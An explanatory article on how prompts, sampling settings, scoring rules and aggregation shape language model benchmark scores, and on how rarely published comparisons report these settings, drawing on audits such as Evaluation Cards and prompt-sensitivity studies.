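# Comparing language models by benchmark scores when evaluation settings are unreported

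## What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. People compare language models, which are programs that generate text piece by piece, by running them on the same benchmark. They usually publish each model's result as a single number, such as "75% correct". Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, researchers use them to follow progress, and buyers use them to choose a product. Many tables average scores from several benchmarks under a heading like general capability, safety or trustworthiness.

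A benchmark score depends partly on how the test was run. Someone had to decide how to word the questions, how much text the model could produce, what would count as an answer and how to combine the marks. These choices are the *evaluation settings*, which cover everything about running and scoring a test apart from the model and the questions themselves. The conventions for choosing and reporting them are new. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, issued a call for comments titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asked which terms the field should standardise.

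### From one question to one number

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole procedure as a chain of functions, each of which works on the output of the one before:

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

Here $m$ is the model, $b$ the benchmark and $S_b(m)$ the published score. The remaining terms, from the inside out, are the dataset $D$, the prompt specification $P$, the inference procedure $I$ (inference means running a trained model), extraction and scoring $E$, and aggregation $A$. The terms have subscripts because each benchmark has its own version of every stage.

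Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and one of them asks which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere: (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide or (D) argon. The benchmark file stores this as a row with the question, the four options and the correct answer, "B". $D$ covers everything the makers decided when they built the file, including which subjects to include, how many questions to write and which option to mark as correct. An evaluator who runs only part of the file, such as the questions in English, also changes $D$.

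$P$ turns the row into a prompt, the text that the model receives. A template supplies the wording around the question, such as an instruction to answer with only the letter, or to reason first and put the letter on the last line. A *zero-shot* prompt has only the instruction and the question, while a *few-shot* prompt adds solved examples in front (five of them if it is "five-shot"). There may also be a system message, a general instruction before the question, such as one telling the model that it is a cybersecurity expert.

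Which prompt works depends on the kind of model. A *base model* has been through only the first phase of training, in which it learned to continue text. Given a bare question, it may well produce another question, so the prompt includes solved examples to set the pattern. An *instruction-tuned* model has been trained further to follow requests. This training normally uses chat formatting, meaning markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, so leaving the markers out gives the model input unlike its training data.

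At stage $I$ the model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each possible next token $i$ it computes a raw value $z_i$, and the software turns these values into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*. If there were only two candidates, with values 2 and 1, the first would have a 73% chance at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. Temperature 0 would require dividing by zero, so by convention the software takes the top candidate every time. Two related settings, top-p and top-k, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. At temperatures above 0, the same model can answer B on one run and D on the next, so careful evaluators run several trials, where a trial is one attempt at one question.

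Other inference settings affect the length of the output. The *token budget* is the maximum length of text that the model may produce for one answer, including its reasoning, and a stop sequence is a string of characters that ends generation. Both matter more for models with a *reasoning mode*, in which the model writes out intermediate working before its final answer. Users can often also set the amount of working, which is called reasoning effort. A budget that is ample for a single-letter answer can run out partway through the working, which leaves no answer to mark.

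$E$ covers how the answer is extracted and scored. If the model writes "Nitrogen makes up about 78% of the air, so B is correct," an extraction rule, typically a search pattern, has to get the "B" out of that sentence. A loose pattern will find it, but one that accepts only a line beginning with "Answer:" will find nothing. The scoring rule then compares the extracted letter with the key and gives 1 or 0, or perhaps partial credit if a question has several right options.

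Simple pattern matching can't grade free-text answers, so evaluators often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge needs its own prompt and temperature, which add a second set of settings to the evaluation. In safety tests, the judge may label each answer "safe", "harmful" or "neither", and the *ambiguity rate* is the share of answers it labels "neither".

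There is also a way to score multiple-choice questions without generating any text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set it out in detail. The software takes each option as a string of tokens $y_0, y_1, \ldots$ and computes how probable the model makes that string after the prompt $x$:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

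The option with the highest total is the model's answer. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so options with more tokens tend to have lower totals. "Carbon dioxide" may lose to "argon" only because it is longer. Some evaluators therefore divide the total by the number of tokens or bytes, which can change which option wins. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

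$E$ also includes the decision about how to score responses in which the software finds no readable answer. Suppose the model gets 150 of the 200 questions right and 30 wrong, and the software finds no readable answer for the other 20. Counting those 20 as wrong gives 150/200, or 75%. Dropping them gives 150/180, or 83%. Either figure could appear in a table as "accuracy".

$A$ combines the marks. It is a plain mean when the questions form a single list, but many benchmarks divide them into subjects. If 150 of the 200 questions are physics, with 120 right, and 50 are law, with 30 right, the mean over all questions (the micro average) is 75%, while the mean of the two subject scores, 80% and 60%, is 70% (the macro average). Biderman and colleagues point out that the official script for MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 57 subjects, uses the micro average, and that evaluators often publish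 scores without saying which average they used.

When a benchmark runs repeated trials, the score also depends on the rule for combining them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of its trials, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding on all three of three trials. If the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in three is about 98%. A company that offers the tool to customers will care about the 42% figure, while a developer who wants to know whether the tool can ever find a solution will care about the 98% figure.

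### Averages of averages

The formula covers a single benchmark, but published tables often combine several. A *category average* is the mean of several benchmark scores under one label, such as safety. An *overall score* combines several benchmarks or category averages into one number. Each requires further choices about what to include and how much weight to give it.

Leaderboards usually store a result as a model, a benchmark name and a number. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, argue that this format has too little structure and replace it with a path through five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite that combines several benchmarks, the individual benchmark, a split (one part of that benchmark, such as algebra) and the metric (the scoring rule). In their example, a claim about GPT-5 "on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced-math split of MATH-500,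 a version of MATH within the MATH family as presented by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Someone else's score "on MATH" could differ at any of these levels.

### What the score belongs to

Because $S_b(m)$ is the output of the whole chain, changing $P$, $I$, $E$ or $A$ can change the score without any change to the model. Berriche and colleagues call the score "conditional on the full pipeline", and their audit of cybersecurity tests found that a single choice could reorder models. "Model X scores 75% on this benchmark" is therefore incomplete without the procedure, much as a boiling point is incomplete without the air pressure. The audit divides the procedure into nine fields: prompt template, chat formatting, the rules for choosing tokens (temperature and related settings), token budget, stop sequences, extraction rule, scoring rule, the treatment of unreadable answers, and aggregation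 rule. Evaluation settings, as the term is used here, also include tools and hosting.

The model $m$ also needs to be identified carefully. A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of size. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so they have two sizes. The number of total parameters largely determines how much memory the model needs, and the number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes. The name Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives both, 35 billion total and 3 billion active. A *small language model* is one small enough to run cheaply or on-device, usually with under about ten billion parameters. There is no agreed cutoff, and one would be awkward to apply to the Qwen model, which is small by active parameters but not by total parameters. "Instruct" in a model's name usually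 marks the instruction-tuned version.

Software runs most of the chain. A *harness* sends the test questions to the model, collects the answers and scores them. Biderman and colleagues maintain a popular one, the LM Evaluation Harness. A *scaffold* gives a model tools, instructions and a working loop so that it can act as an agent, which works through a task in many steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is an example. People use the two words loosely, and Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) to address the confusion. Anthropic, for example, calls a scaffold an "agent harness", and says that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating "the harness and the model working together". The scaffold is part of $I$ in the formula, where a single response becomes a long series of responses and tool results.

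It also matters who ran the evaluation software. A *first-party score* comes from the model's own developer, and a *third-party score* comes from anyone else. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026), a shared format for storing evaluation results, records this for every entry because incentives and reproducibility can differ between the two. The label gives no information about the settings, though, since a developer may publish all of them and an outside evaluator none.

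### Three cases that look alike in a table

Suppose a table gives model X 75 and model Y 71. Write $S$ for the procedure behind X's score and $S'$ for the procedure behind Y's. The gap of four points then splits in two:

$$S(X) - S'(Y) = [S(X) - S(Y)] + [S(Y) - S'(Y)]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the models under one procedure, and the second is how much one model's score changes between the procedures. A reader normally wants to know the first, but the difference between the reported scores is the sum of both.

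When the settings are known and equal, the second bracket is zero apart from run-to-run noise. The clean way to make them so is a *common-settings comparison*, in which one evaluator runs every model with the same declared settings. The first bracket is still only the difference under that procedure, and another procedure might favour Y, for instance because its template suits Y better. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member government network, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators always mark outputs in the same way. It says that whether they should also hold prompts and generation settings equal depends on the aim, since finding the most each model can do may require prompting each one differently.

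Settings can also be known and different. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, compared how four public code repositories set up GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test of 198 questions:

| Repository | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Answer format in the prompt | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | None given | None | 0 (for models reached through an online service) |
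| OpenAI simple-evals | Yes | Letter on the last line | Varies with the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | No | One of the four letters | None | 1.0 |
| Groq openbench | No | Letter on the last line | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

If X's score came from the first repository and Y's from the third, readers should not treat the gap as a difference between the models. But they can see the problem, and anyone with access to Y can measure the second bracket by running Y under X's settings.

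When the settings are unknown, the second bracket still has some value, possibly zero, but the reader cannot work it out. The reader also cannot assume that a blank means the default, because the table shows four repositories for one simple test with three different default temperatures. Batzner and colleagues leave an unknown setting empty in their records and mark it as absent, so that later users don't mistake a guess for a fact. Partial disclosure has the same problem, since a report that gives the temperature but omits the prompt leaves the effect of the prompt unknown.

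Documentation can also make settings seem known when they aren't. The paper that introduced CyberMetric, a cybersecurity test, specifies a temperature of 1.0, but Berriche and colleagues found that the program released with it sets no temperature, so each run uses the hosting service's default. Someone who reports following CyberMetric's standard procedure could have used either 1.0 or that default. A single table can also combine scores from the compiler's own runs, a leaderboard that publishes its code, and developers' announcements, all printed to the same decimal place.

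## Which settings published comparisons leave out

Readers who don't know the settings behind two scores can't tell how much of the gap between them is due to the models. Several groups have counted how often published results omit these settings. The largest count comes from Evaluation Cards, the project that files each score under a path from benchmark family down to metric. By June 2026, Reuel and colleagues had collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and their software checked which settings each result included.

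### What one record contains

The collection takes its results from Every Eval Ever, the shared format that Batzner and colleagues designed. One record that Reuel and colleagues reproduce comes from the software company Writer, which tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking model on GPQA-Diamond.

| Part of the record | What it stores | Value for this test |
|---|---|---|
| Source metadata | Who reported the score, and their relation to the developer | Writer, third party |
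| Evaluation library | Harness and version | wasp 0.3.0 |
| Source data | Copy and split of the dataset | A copy hosted on Hugging Face, "train" split |
| Metric configuration | Scoring rule, range and direction | Accuracy, 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Score details | The score | 0.843 |
| Timestamp | When the test took place | 18 April 2026 |
| Generation configuration | Temperature, top-p, token budget, prompt template, reasoning mode | Empty |

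The score corresponds to 167 correct answers out of 198. Someone repeating the test would know which harness and copy of the questions to use, but would have to guess the temperature, token budget and prompt.

Evaluation Cards joins each record to a description of the benchmark and to basic facts about the model, and then computes four signals. The reproducibility signal flags a result $r$ when any required field is empty:

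$$G(r) = 1 - \prod_{f \in F} \mathrm{pop}(f, r)$$

Here $\mathrm{pop}(f, r)$ is 1 if field $f$ has a value and 0 if it doesn't, so a single empty field triggers a flag. For most benchmarks, the required set $F$ contains only the temperature and the token budget. For agent benchmarks, it also contains the harness, the evaluation plan and the run limits. The other signals cover who reported the score, how many of 28 documentation fields are filled in for the benchmark, and whether scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than a threshold.

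### How many results lack settings

Of the collection's 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lack at least one required field. The token budget is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and the limits are always missing. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 pairs of model and benchmark that have both first-party and third-party scores. On average, the first-party entries filled 0.0% of the required fields and the third-party entries filled 16.6%.

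These are counts of empty cells in a database, and the missing values may still be in the original documents. Results come from converters for common harnesses, software that copies leaderboards, and volunteers. If a leaderboard has no temperature column, the copying software leaves that field empty. Another record in the collection takes GPT-4o's scores from a summary file of HELM, a public evaluation project at Stanford, and lists both the harness version and the hosting platform as "unknown". HELM's code is public, so a determined reader could probably recover some of the missing details.

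The round numbers also look suspicious. Limits on agent runs are missing in 100% of cases, probably because nothing in the import process fills that field. Some papers do publish such limits. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports that the paper for AgentBench, a set of agent tests in eight environments, gives a maximum of between 8 and 35 turns depending on the environment. The 0.0% for first-party scores may be misleading too, because a developer may give its settings deep inside a long PDF, and they will stay out of the database until somebody types them in.

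The 96.5% figure is probably too high an estimate of the share of results with settings that nobody published, but it is probably too low an estimate of the share that an outsider could not repeat from the record. An ordinary benchmark result needs only two fields to avoid the flag, so it can pass without the prompt, the extraction rule or the treatment of unreadable answers. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps belong to the public record and would appear on "any platform ingesting the same sources". That holds if the platform also reads those sources in the same way. A better test would be to draw a few hundred flagged results at random and search the original papers, system cards and code by hand for the missing values.

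Their figure for benchmark documentation is much weaker evidence. The median benchmark has three of the 28 fields filled (10.7%). But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description card, so the median benchmark has no card. A language model writes these cards from each benchmark's paper and web pages. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has scores, the 64 with cards averaged 93%. The median therefore mostly reflects how many cards the software has produced so far, rather than how well benchmark makers document their tests.

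### When organisations disagree

Missing settings would matter less if everyone who tested a model got about the same score. That is hard to check, because 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark have scores from only one party. For the rest, Evaluation Cards flags a divergence when

$$\frac{\max_p \sigma(p) - \min_p \sigma(p)}{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min}} > 0.05$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the score from party $p$ and the denominator is the range of the metric. For accuracy, this means a gap of more than five percentage points.

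Reuel and colleagues found that scores diverge in 7.2% of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with several reporters, but in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric. The first rate is lower mostly because its denominator includes pairs whose scores presumably can't be compared, since the organisations used different metrics or different parts of the test. The 51.9% is more relevant to someone looking at two comparable scores, but the 181 groups are not a random sample.

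Chance alone can also produce a gap larger than the five-point threshold. If two organisations run one model on GPQA-Diamond with identical settings, and the model always gets 118 of the 198 questions right, always gets 20 wrong and has a 50% chance on each of the other 60, its expected score is 75%. Two single runs will differ by more than five points about 8% of the time. Such gaps are much more likely on short tests. AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems, so a difference of two problems is 6.7 points. If the model always gets 18 right, always gets 3 wrong and has a 50% chance on each of the other 9, its expected score is again 75%, but two single runs will differ by more than five points 48% of the time. Averaging over repeated runs makes these gaps less likely, but they become more likely as more organisations report scores, because the rule compares the highest score with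 the lowest.

On long tests, the rule instead misses real gaps. With 12,000 questions, it doesn't flag a four-point gap, even though that is at least six times the standard error of the difference. The count of 94 therefore includes some gaps that are only noise and omits some that are real.

Mismatched names are another source of error. The software has to recognise when differently spelled names refer to the same thing, and in samples of 200 names of each type it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. A wrong match can put two different tests in one group and create a divergence, while a missed match hides one. In one published example, "Llama 3.2" has two scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU: 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from another evaluator, Arcadia Impact. These scores may belong to different models, because Llama 3.2 is a family of models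 with between 1 billion and 90 billion parameters.

Some gaps between published scores are too large to be due to chance. GPT-5's scores on the 500 problems of MATH-500 range from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% on Artificial Analysis, a gap of more than eight standard errors. The evaluation procedure or the model version must have differed, or a score was copied incorrectly, but the database records too few settings to show which.

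### Where rivals' scores come from

A developer that releases a model usually prints its scores next to those of rivals. It can run the rival models itself or copy numbers published elsewhere. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) counted both practices in 40 technical reports for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The reports were a random sample, stratified by year, of the 64 linked from the documentation of a Hugging Face software library. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded each report independently and had to support every judgement with a verbatim quotation. A program checked that the quotations appeared in the reports, and a third model settled disagreements.

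Eight of the 40 reports reran the rival models under one setup. Twenty-two took some or all of the rival scores from other reports. For nine of the remaining ten, the coding table has "NR" (evidently "not reported") for both practices, so their readers can't tell where the comparison scores came from.

No human has checked the coding yet. The two models agreed about rerunning in 85% of reports and about copying in 82%, so either count could be off by a few reports. The sample also probably makes the field's reporting look better than it is, because 80 of the library's 171 model designs link to no paper and so could not be selected. The study excludes closed models.

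Rerunning rival models removes differences in procedure within one table, but it doesn't tell readers what the procedure was. The Mistral 7B report, one of the eight, says its authors "re-run all benchmarks with our own evaluation pipeline for fair comparison". Readers can compare the models in that table with each other, but they would need the details of the pipeline to compare them with a model in someone else's table.

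Copying is also impossible if the rival's developer never published a score on the same test. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The study covers announcements and blog posts but not system cards, which often contain more results, so the true overlap between developers is larger. However, the researchers merged variants of a benchmark under one name unless the test logic was fundamentally different. When an announcement mentioned LiveCodeBench, a coding test that changes over time, without giving the version, they inferred it from the release date. Two developers listed under the same benchmark name may therefore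 have run different questions.

### A release table from November 2026

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, presents the company's latest flagship, one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2. In *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, Vonk (2026) went through the table of fourteen benchmarks that Anthropic published with the release. The table compares Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

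For Anthropic's own models, the release does specify some settings. As Vonk points out, the cybersecurity and biology results under Fable 5.2's name come from Mythos 5.2, and the table lists Opus 5.5 "without safeguards". Ordinary Fable 5.2 customers get neither configuration. The announcement also gives the reasoning effort for FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's code. Fable 5.2 scores 45.3% at High effort and 49.1% at Xhigh, while the best Opus 5.5 result is 45.5%, so which model is ahead depends on Fable 5.2's effort setting.

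Seven of the fourteen rows have a dash for at least one of the two outside models. Vonk writes that Anthropic measured all the scores itself and that the method is in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. That would be a change from June 2026, when the system card for the earlier Claude Fable 5 took competitors' figures from their own published cards, according to an analysis by Digital Applied (2026). According to the same analysis, the card gave Anthropic's own settings as maximum reasoning effort, default sampling and an average over five trials, unless noted otherwise. The dashes in November could be from copying, if the rivals had published no scores for those rows. But a developer that runs every model itself may also leave dashes, because it lacks access to a rival's model or decides not to pay for a run.

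Under the June arrangement, the settings for each rival model are the ones its developer used, and a reader has to look them up in each model's card. Even for Anthropic's own model, "default sampling" doesn't specify the values used, so anyone who reruns the test later has to find out what the default was in June 2026.

Published settings can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed corrections two days after its release in June. One changed the effort level behind Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". Another replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections. If the card had omitted the effort level, there would have been nothing to correct, but readers would have known less.

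A scoring rule given in a footnote can affect a ranking. In the September 2026 table for Fable 5.1, as the software company Vellum presents it, Fable 5.1 scores 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6%, and the older Fable 5 scores 17.1%. However, Fable 5 received a zero on every task where its safeguards intervened. If they intervened on a fifth of the tasks, Fable 5 solved about 21% of the tasks it could attempt, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on that measure. Counting these tasks as zeros is sensible for a buyer who will face the same safeguards, but not for a researcher who wants to know how much the underlying model improved.

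Outside evaluators of Fable 5 faced the same choice. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, requests that triggered the safeguards through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal, which the evaluator could count as a failure or avoid by sending the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Two third-party scores for "Fable 5" could therefore include different amounts of another model's work.

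### What the benchmark's own paper specifies

A developer that leaves out a setting may be relying on the benchmark's documentation to supply it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs. The two evaluators had used different scaffolds, one of which was the official version. Its maintainers had since changed its label, so even the phrase "the official scaffold" no longer identified a particular program.

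One study scored the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, together with their code repositories, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five fields. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older tests with fixed questions.

| Field | What it covers | Agent mean | Older tests' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
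| Harness and scaffold | Scaffold, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, engine, sampling, seed, date, number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Counts of failures by cause | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers got full marks for the second field, mainly because of how they described the software environment. Evaluators often package this environment as a container image, a file with all the programs an agent will use. Several papers identify the image by a tag, which its owner can later attach to a different image. A digest would identify the exact image because it is computed from the contents and changes whenever they do, but none of the eight papers gives one.

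Without the harness field, the average for agent benchmarks would fall slightly, to 0.36. The field therefore doesn't explain why agent benchmarks average less than the older tests, which don't have it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it does. The gap comes from benchmark identity, cost and failure counts. On inference settings, which include temperature and token budget, the agent papers score slightly higher than the older ones.

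One person did the scoring in a single pass and did not award half and full marks entirely consistently. The AgentBench paper got full marks for inference settings because it states the sampling method and the number of attempts. The SWE-bench paper also states both but got half marks because it doesn't name the software that ran the open-weight model, though the AgentBench paper doesn't either. Giving SWE-bench full marks would raise the agent average by only about 0.01. For two of the agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the full papers failed to load in the format the auditor was using, so their low scores of 0.30 are based on abstracts and repositories. Without these two, the average is 0.40.

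Even with these corrections, the benchmark's paper often doesn't specify every setting. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it can't show how well later developers report their scores on them.

### Overlap between training and test data

Two models can be hard to compare even when their settings are identical and fully published, because one of them may have been trained on the test questions. *Train-test overlap* is the extent to which test data appears in a model's training data. It depends on the model and the dataset, so testing both models under the same settings does not remove it.

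In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem using GPT-4's results on programming puzzles from the website Codeforces. OpenAI had reported that contamination was not an issue. An outside user then found that the model solved ten out of ten puzzles from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. A model passed if its training data was public, or if its developer had published a specific figure for the overlap between that data and the benchmarks it reported and had explained the method. Nine models passed, four because their training data was public and five because their developers had published an analysis. The test was lenient, since the researchers did not judge whether the methods were sound. Before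 finalising the scores, they gave the developers of the models that had failed a chance to object or supply more information.

Those figures are two years old and describe models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. More recent evidence on training data is indirect. Only two of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's sample describe the training data mixture fully enough for someone else to rebuild it. The models that coded the reports agreed poorly on that item, so the exact count is uncertain, but outsiders evidently can't measure overlap directly for most of the models in the sample. They can instead look for signs of memorisation, for example by checking whether a model completes a test question word for word. Zhang and colleagues caution that such methods depend on assumptions about how the model was trained, and that a developer could train a model to hide the signs. Evaluation Cards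 don't yet have a structured field for overlap, which appears only in free-text notes on limitations. Reuel and colleagues call adding such a field their most consequential near-term extension.

### Official guidance and reasons for withholding detail

Government guidance does not yet specify which settings every table must contain. NIST's January 2026 document was a call for comments, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that whether models should get the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test. A reader therefore needs to know the purpose as well as the settings. If an evaluator tuned the prompt for each model, the differences between prompts in the record are intentional.

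Evaluators have some good reasons for incomplete reporting, most commonly cost. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi put the cost of running a full agent benchmark at thousands of dollars per model. That expense can justify testing on a subset or copying a rival's score, but not hiding either decision, since a footnote takes almost no effort. Filling in long forms by hand takes time, and Reuel and colleagues note that such forms have seen little use. Both projects use software to do this instead. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines for two open-source agents that save the settings automatically at the end of each run. They also found no false statements in the twelve papers, only omissions, which automatic recording can fix.

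The risk of leaking the test is a better reason. Once questions and prompts are public, they can end up in the training data of the next model. Even unpublished questions can leak when they are sent to a developer's service, since the developer may store them and train future models on them. This is a reason to keep the questions and any solved examples in the prompt private, but not the temperature, the token budget, the number of trials or the averaging rule, none of which gives away an answer. Zhang and colleagues also point out that when the questions are secret, everyone has to trust one organisation's view of whether the test is valid, unless it shares the questions with an independent party.

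Trade secrecy applies mostly to training data and to scaffolds that a company has built for its own products. Developers can still disclose quite a lot about both. The five developers that published overlap analyses did so without releasing their training data. For a secret system prompt, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's format accepts a hash, a short string computed from the text that in practice changes whenever the text does. Matching hashes show that two runs used the same prompt without revealing it. An outsider still couldn't repeat the run or judge whether the prompt favoured one model. Türkoğlu therefore recommends that developers at least name what they are withholding, so that readers know which part of a comparison they can't check.

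## How prompts and generation settings change scores

Readers who can't find the prompt or temperature behind a score can still estimate roughly how much it might have mattered. Several groups have run the same models on the same questions repeatedly, changing one setting at a time. The estimated effects on scores range from almost nothing to 76 points, depending largely on the kind of model and how the software marks the answers.

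### What a prompt changes

Any change to the prompt changes the model's next-token probabilities at least slightly. On most questions the most probable answer stays the same, but when two options have nearly equal probabilities, an extra line break can change which one is more probable.

A prompt's wording affects scores more when it changes how the model works on the question. Adding "Think step by step" leads an ordinary instruction-tuned model to write out intermediate steps that the rest of its answer can build on, while an instruction to reply with one letter prevents this. A model in reasoning mode writes out its steps anyway, so adding "Think step by step" should matter less. Instructions about the answer's format also affect whether the scoring software can find the answer.

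Base models depend most on worked examples, while instruction-tuned models depend most on chat templates, the markers around each turn of a conversation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared results with a maths instruction inside the model's chat template, with the template alone, and with only the question. Instruction-tuned models did best with both the instruction and the template, and lost accuracy when given only the question. Some base models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better without a template, so giving every model the same prompt can disadvantage one kind of model.

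Biderman and colleagues compared older models' scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, under two prompt styles. In the "cloze" style, the software compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. In the "MMLU style", the prompt lists the options with letters, and the software compares the probabilities of the letters.

| Model | Cloze style | MMLU style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
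| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 10 points in one style and by 46 in the MMLU style. Falcon scored 25.9% in the MMLU style, about what guessing would give, so the model apparently couldn't connect the letters with the options. Biderman and colleagues believe that the developers of the Mistral and Llama models used the MMLU style for their published ARC scores, because it reproduced those scores and the other prompts they tried did not. They found no mention of this in the developers' technical reports.

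### Early measurements

The 76-point figure comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the instruction and worked examples the same and changed only the formatting: capital letters, spacing, the separator after a word like "Passage", and the style of list labels. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten plausible formats at random and calculated the spread, the best format's accuracy minus the worst's.

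The median spread in scores across prompt formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Scores still varied with format in larger models, with more worked examples, and after instruction tuning. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Changing the prompt format could also reverse which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under a second format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one format would have had good statistical support for a conclusion that did not hold under the other.

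Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of instructions. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases, checked them by hand, and kept about 5,000 to test 20 models on 39 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger Flan-T5 model by 46%. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

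That last example is the most extreme pair out of thousands, and each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions, so chance probably contributed. Chance is a less likely explanation for the general pattern, because the choice of instructions made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases. Agreement between the model rankings produced by different paraphrases, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder ones. Only the prompts for the harder tasks included an example of the expected answer format. The two groups also differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that some of the instability came from models giving answers in a format that the scoring software wasn't designed to handle.

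### GPQA-Diamond under different prompts

The four public repositories that Epoch AI compared on GPQA-Diamond differ in the ways that these early studies identified as problems. Only two prompt for step-by-step reasoning, instructions about the answer's format vary across the four, and default temperatures range from 0 to 1.0.

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond with gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model, set to high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about twelve of the benchmark's 198 questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by a similar amount when Epoch AI kept the implementation the same. The experiment shows no sign of a prompt effect, but a real difference of two or three points could easily have gone undetected. Epoch AI also reports that developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores match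 those from independent runs, which would be surprising if the choice of prompt template mattered a lot.

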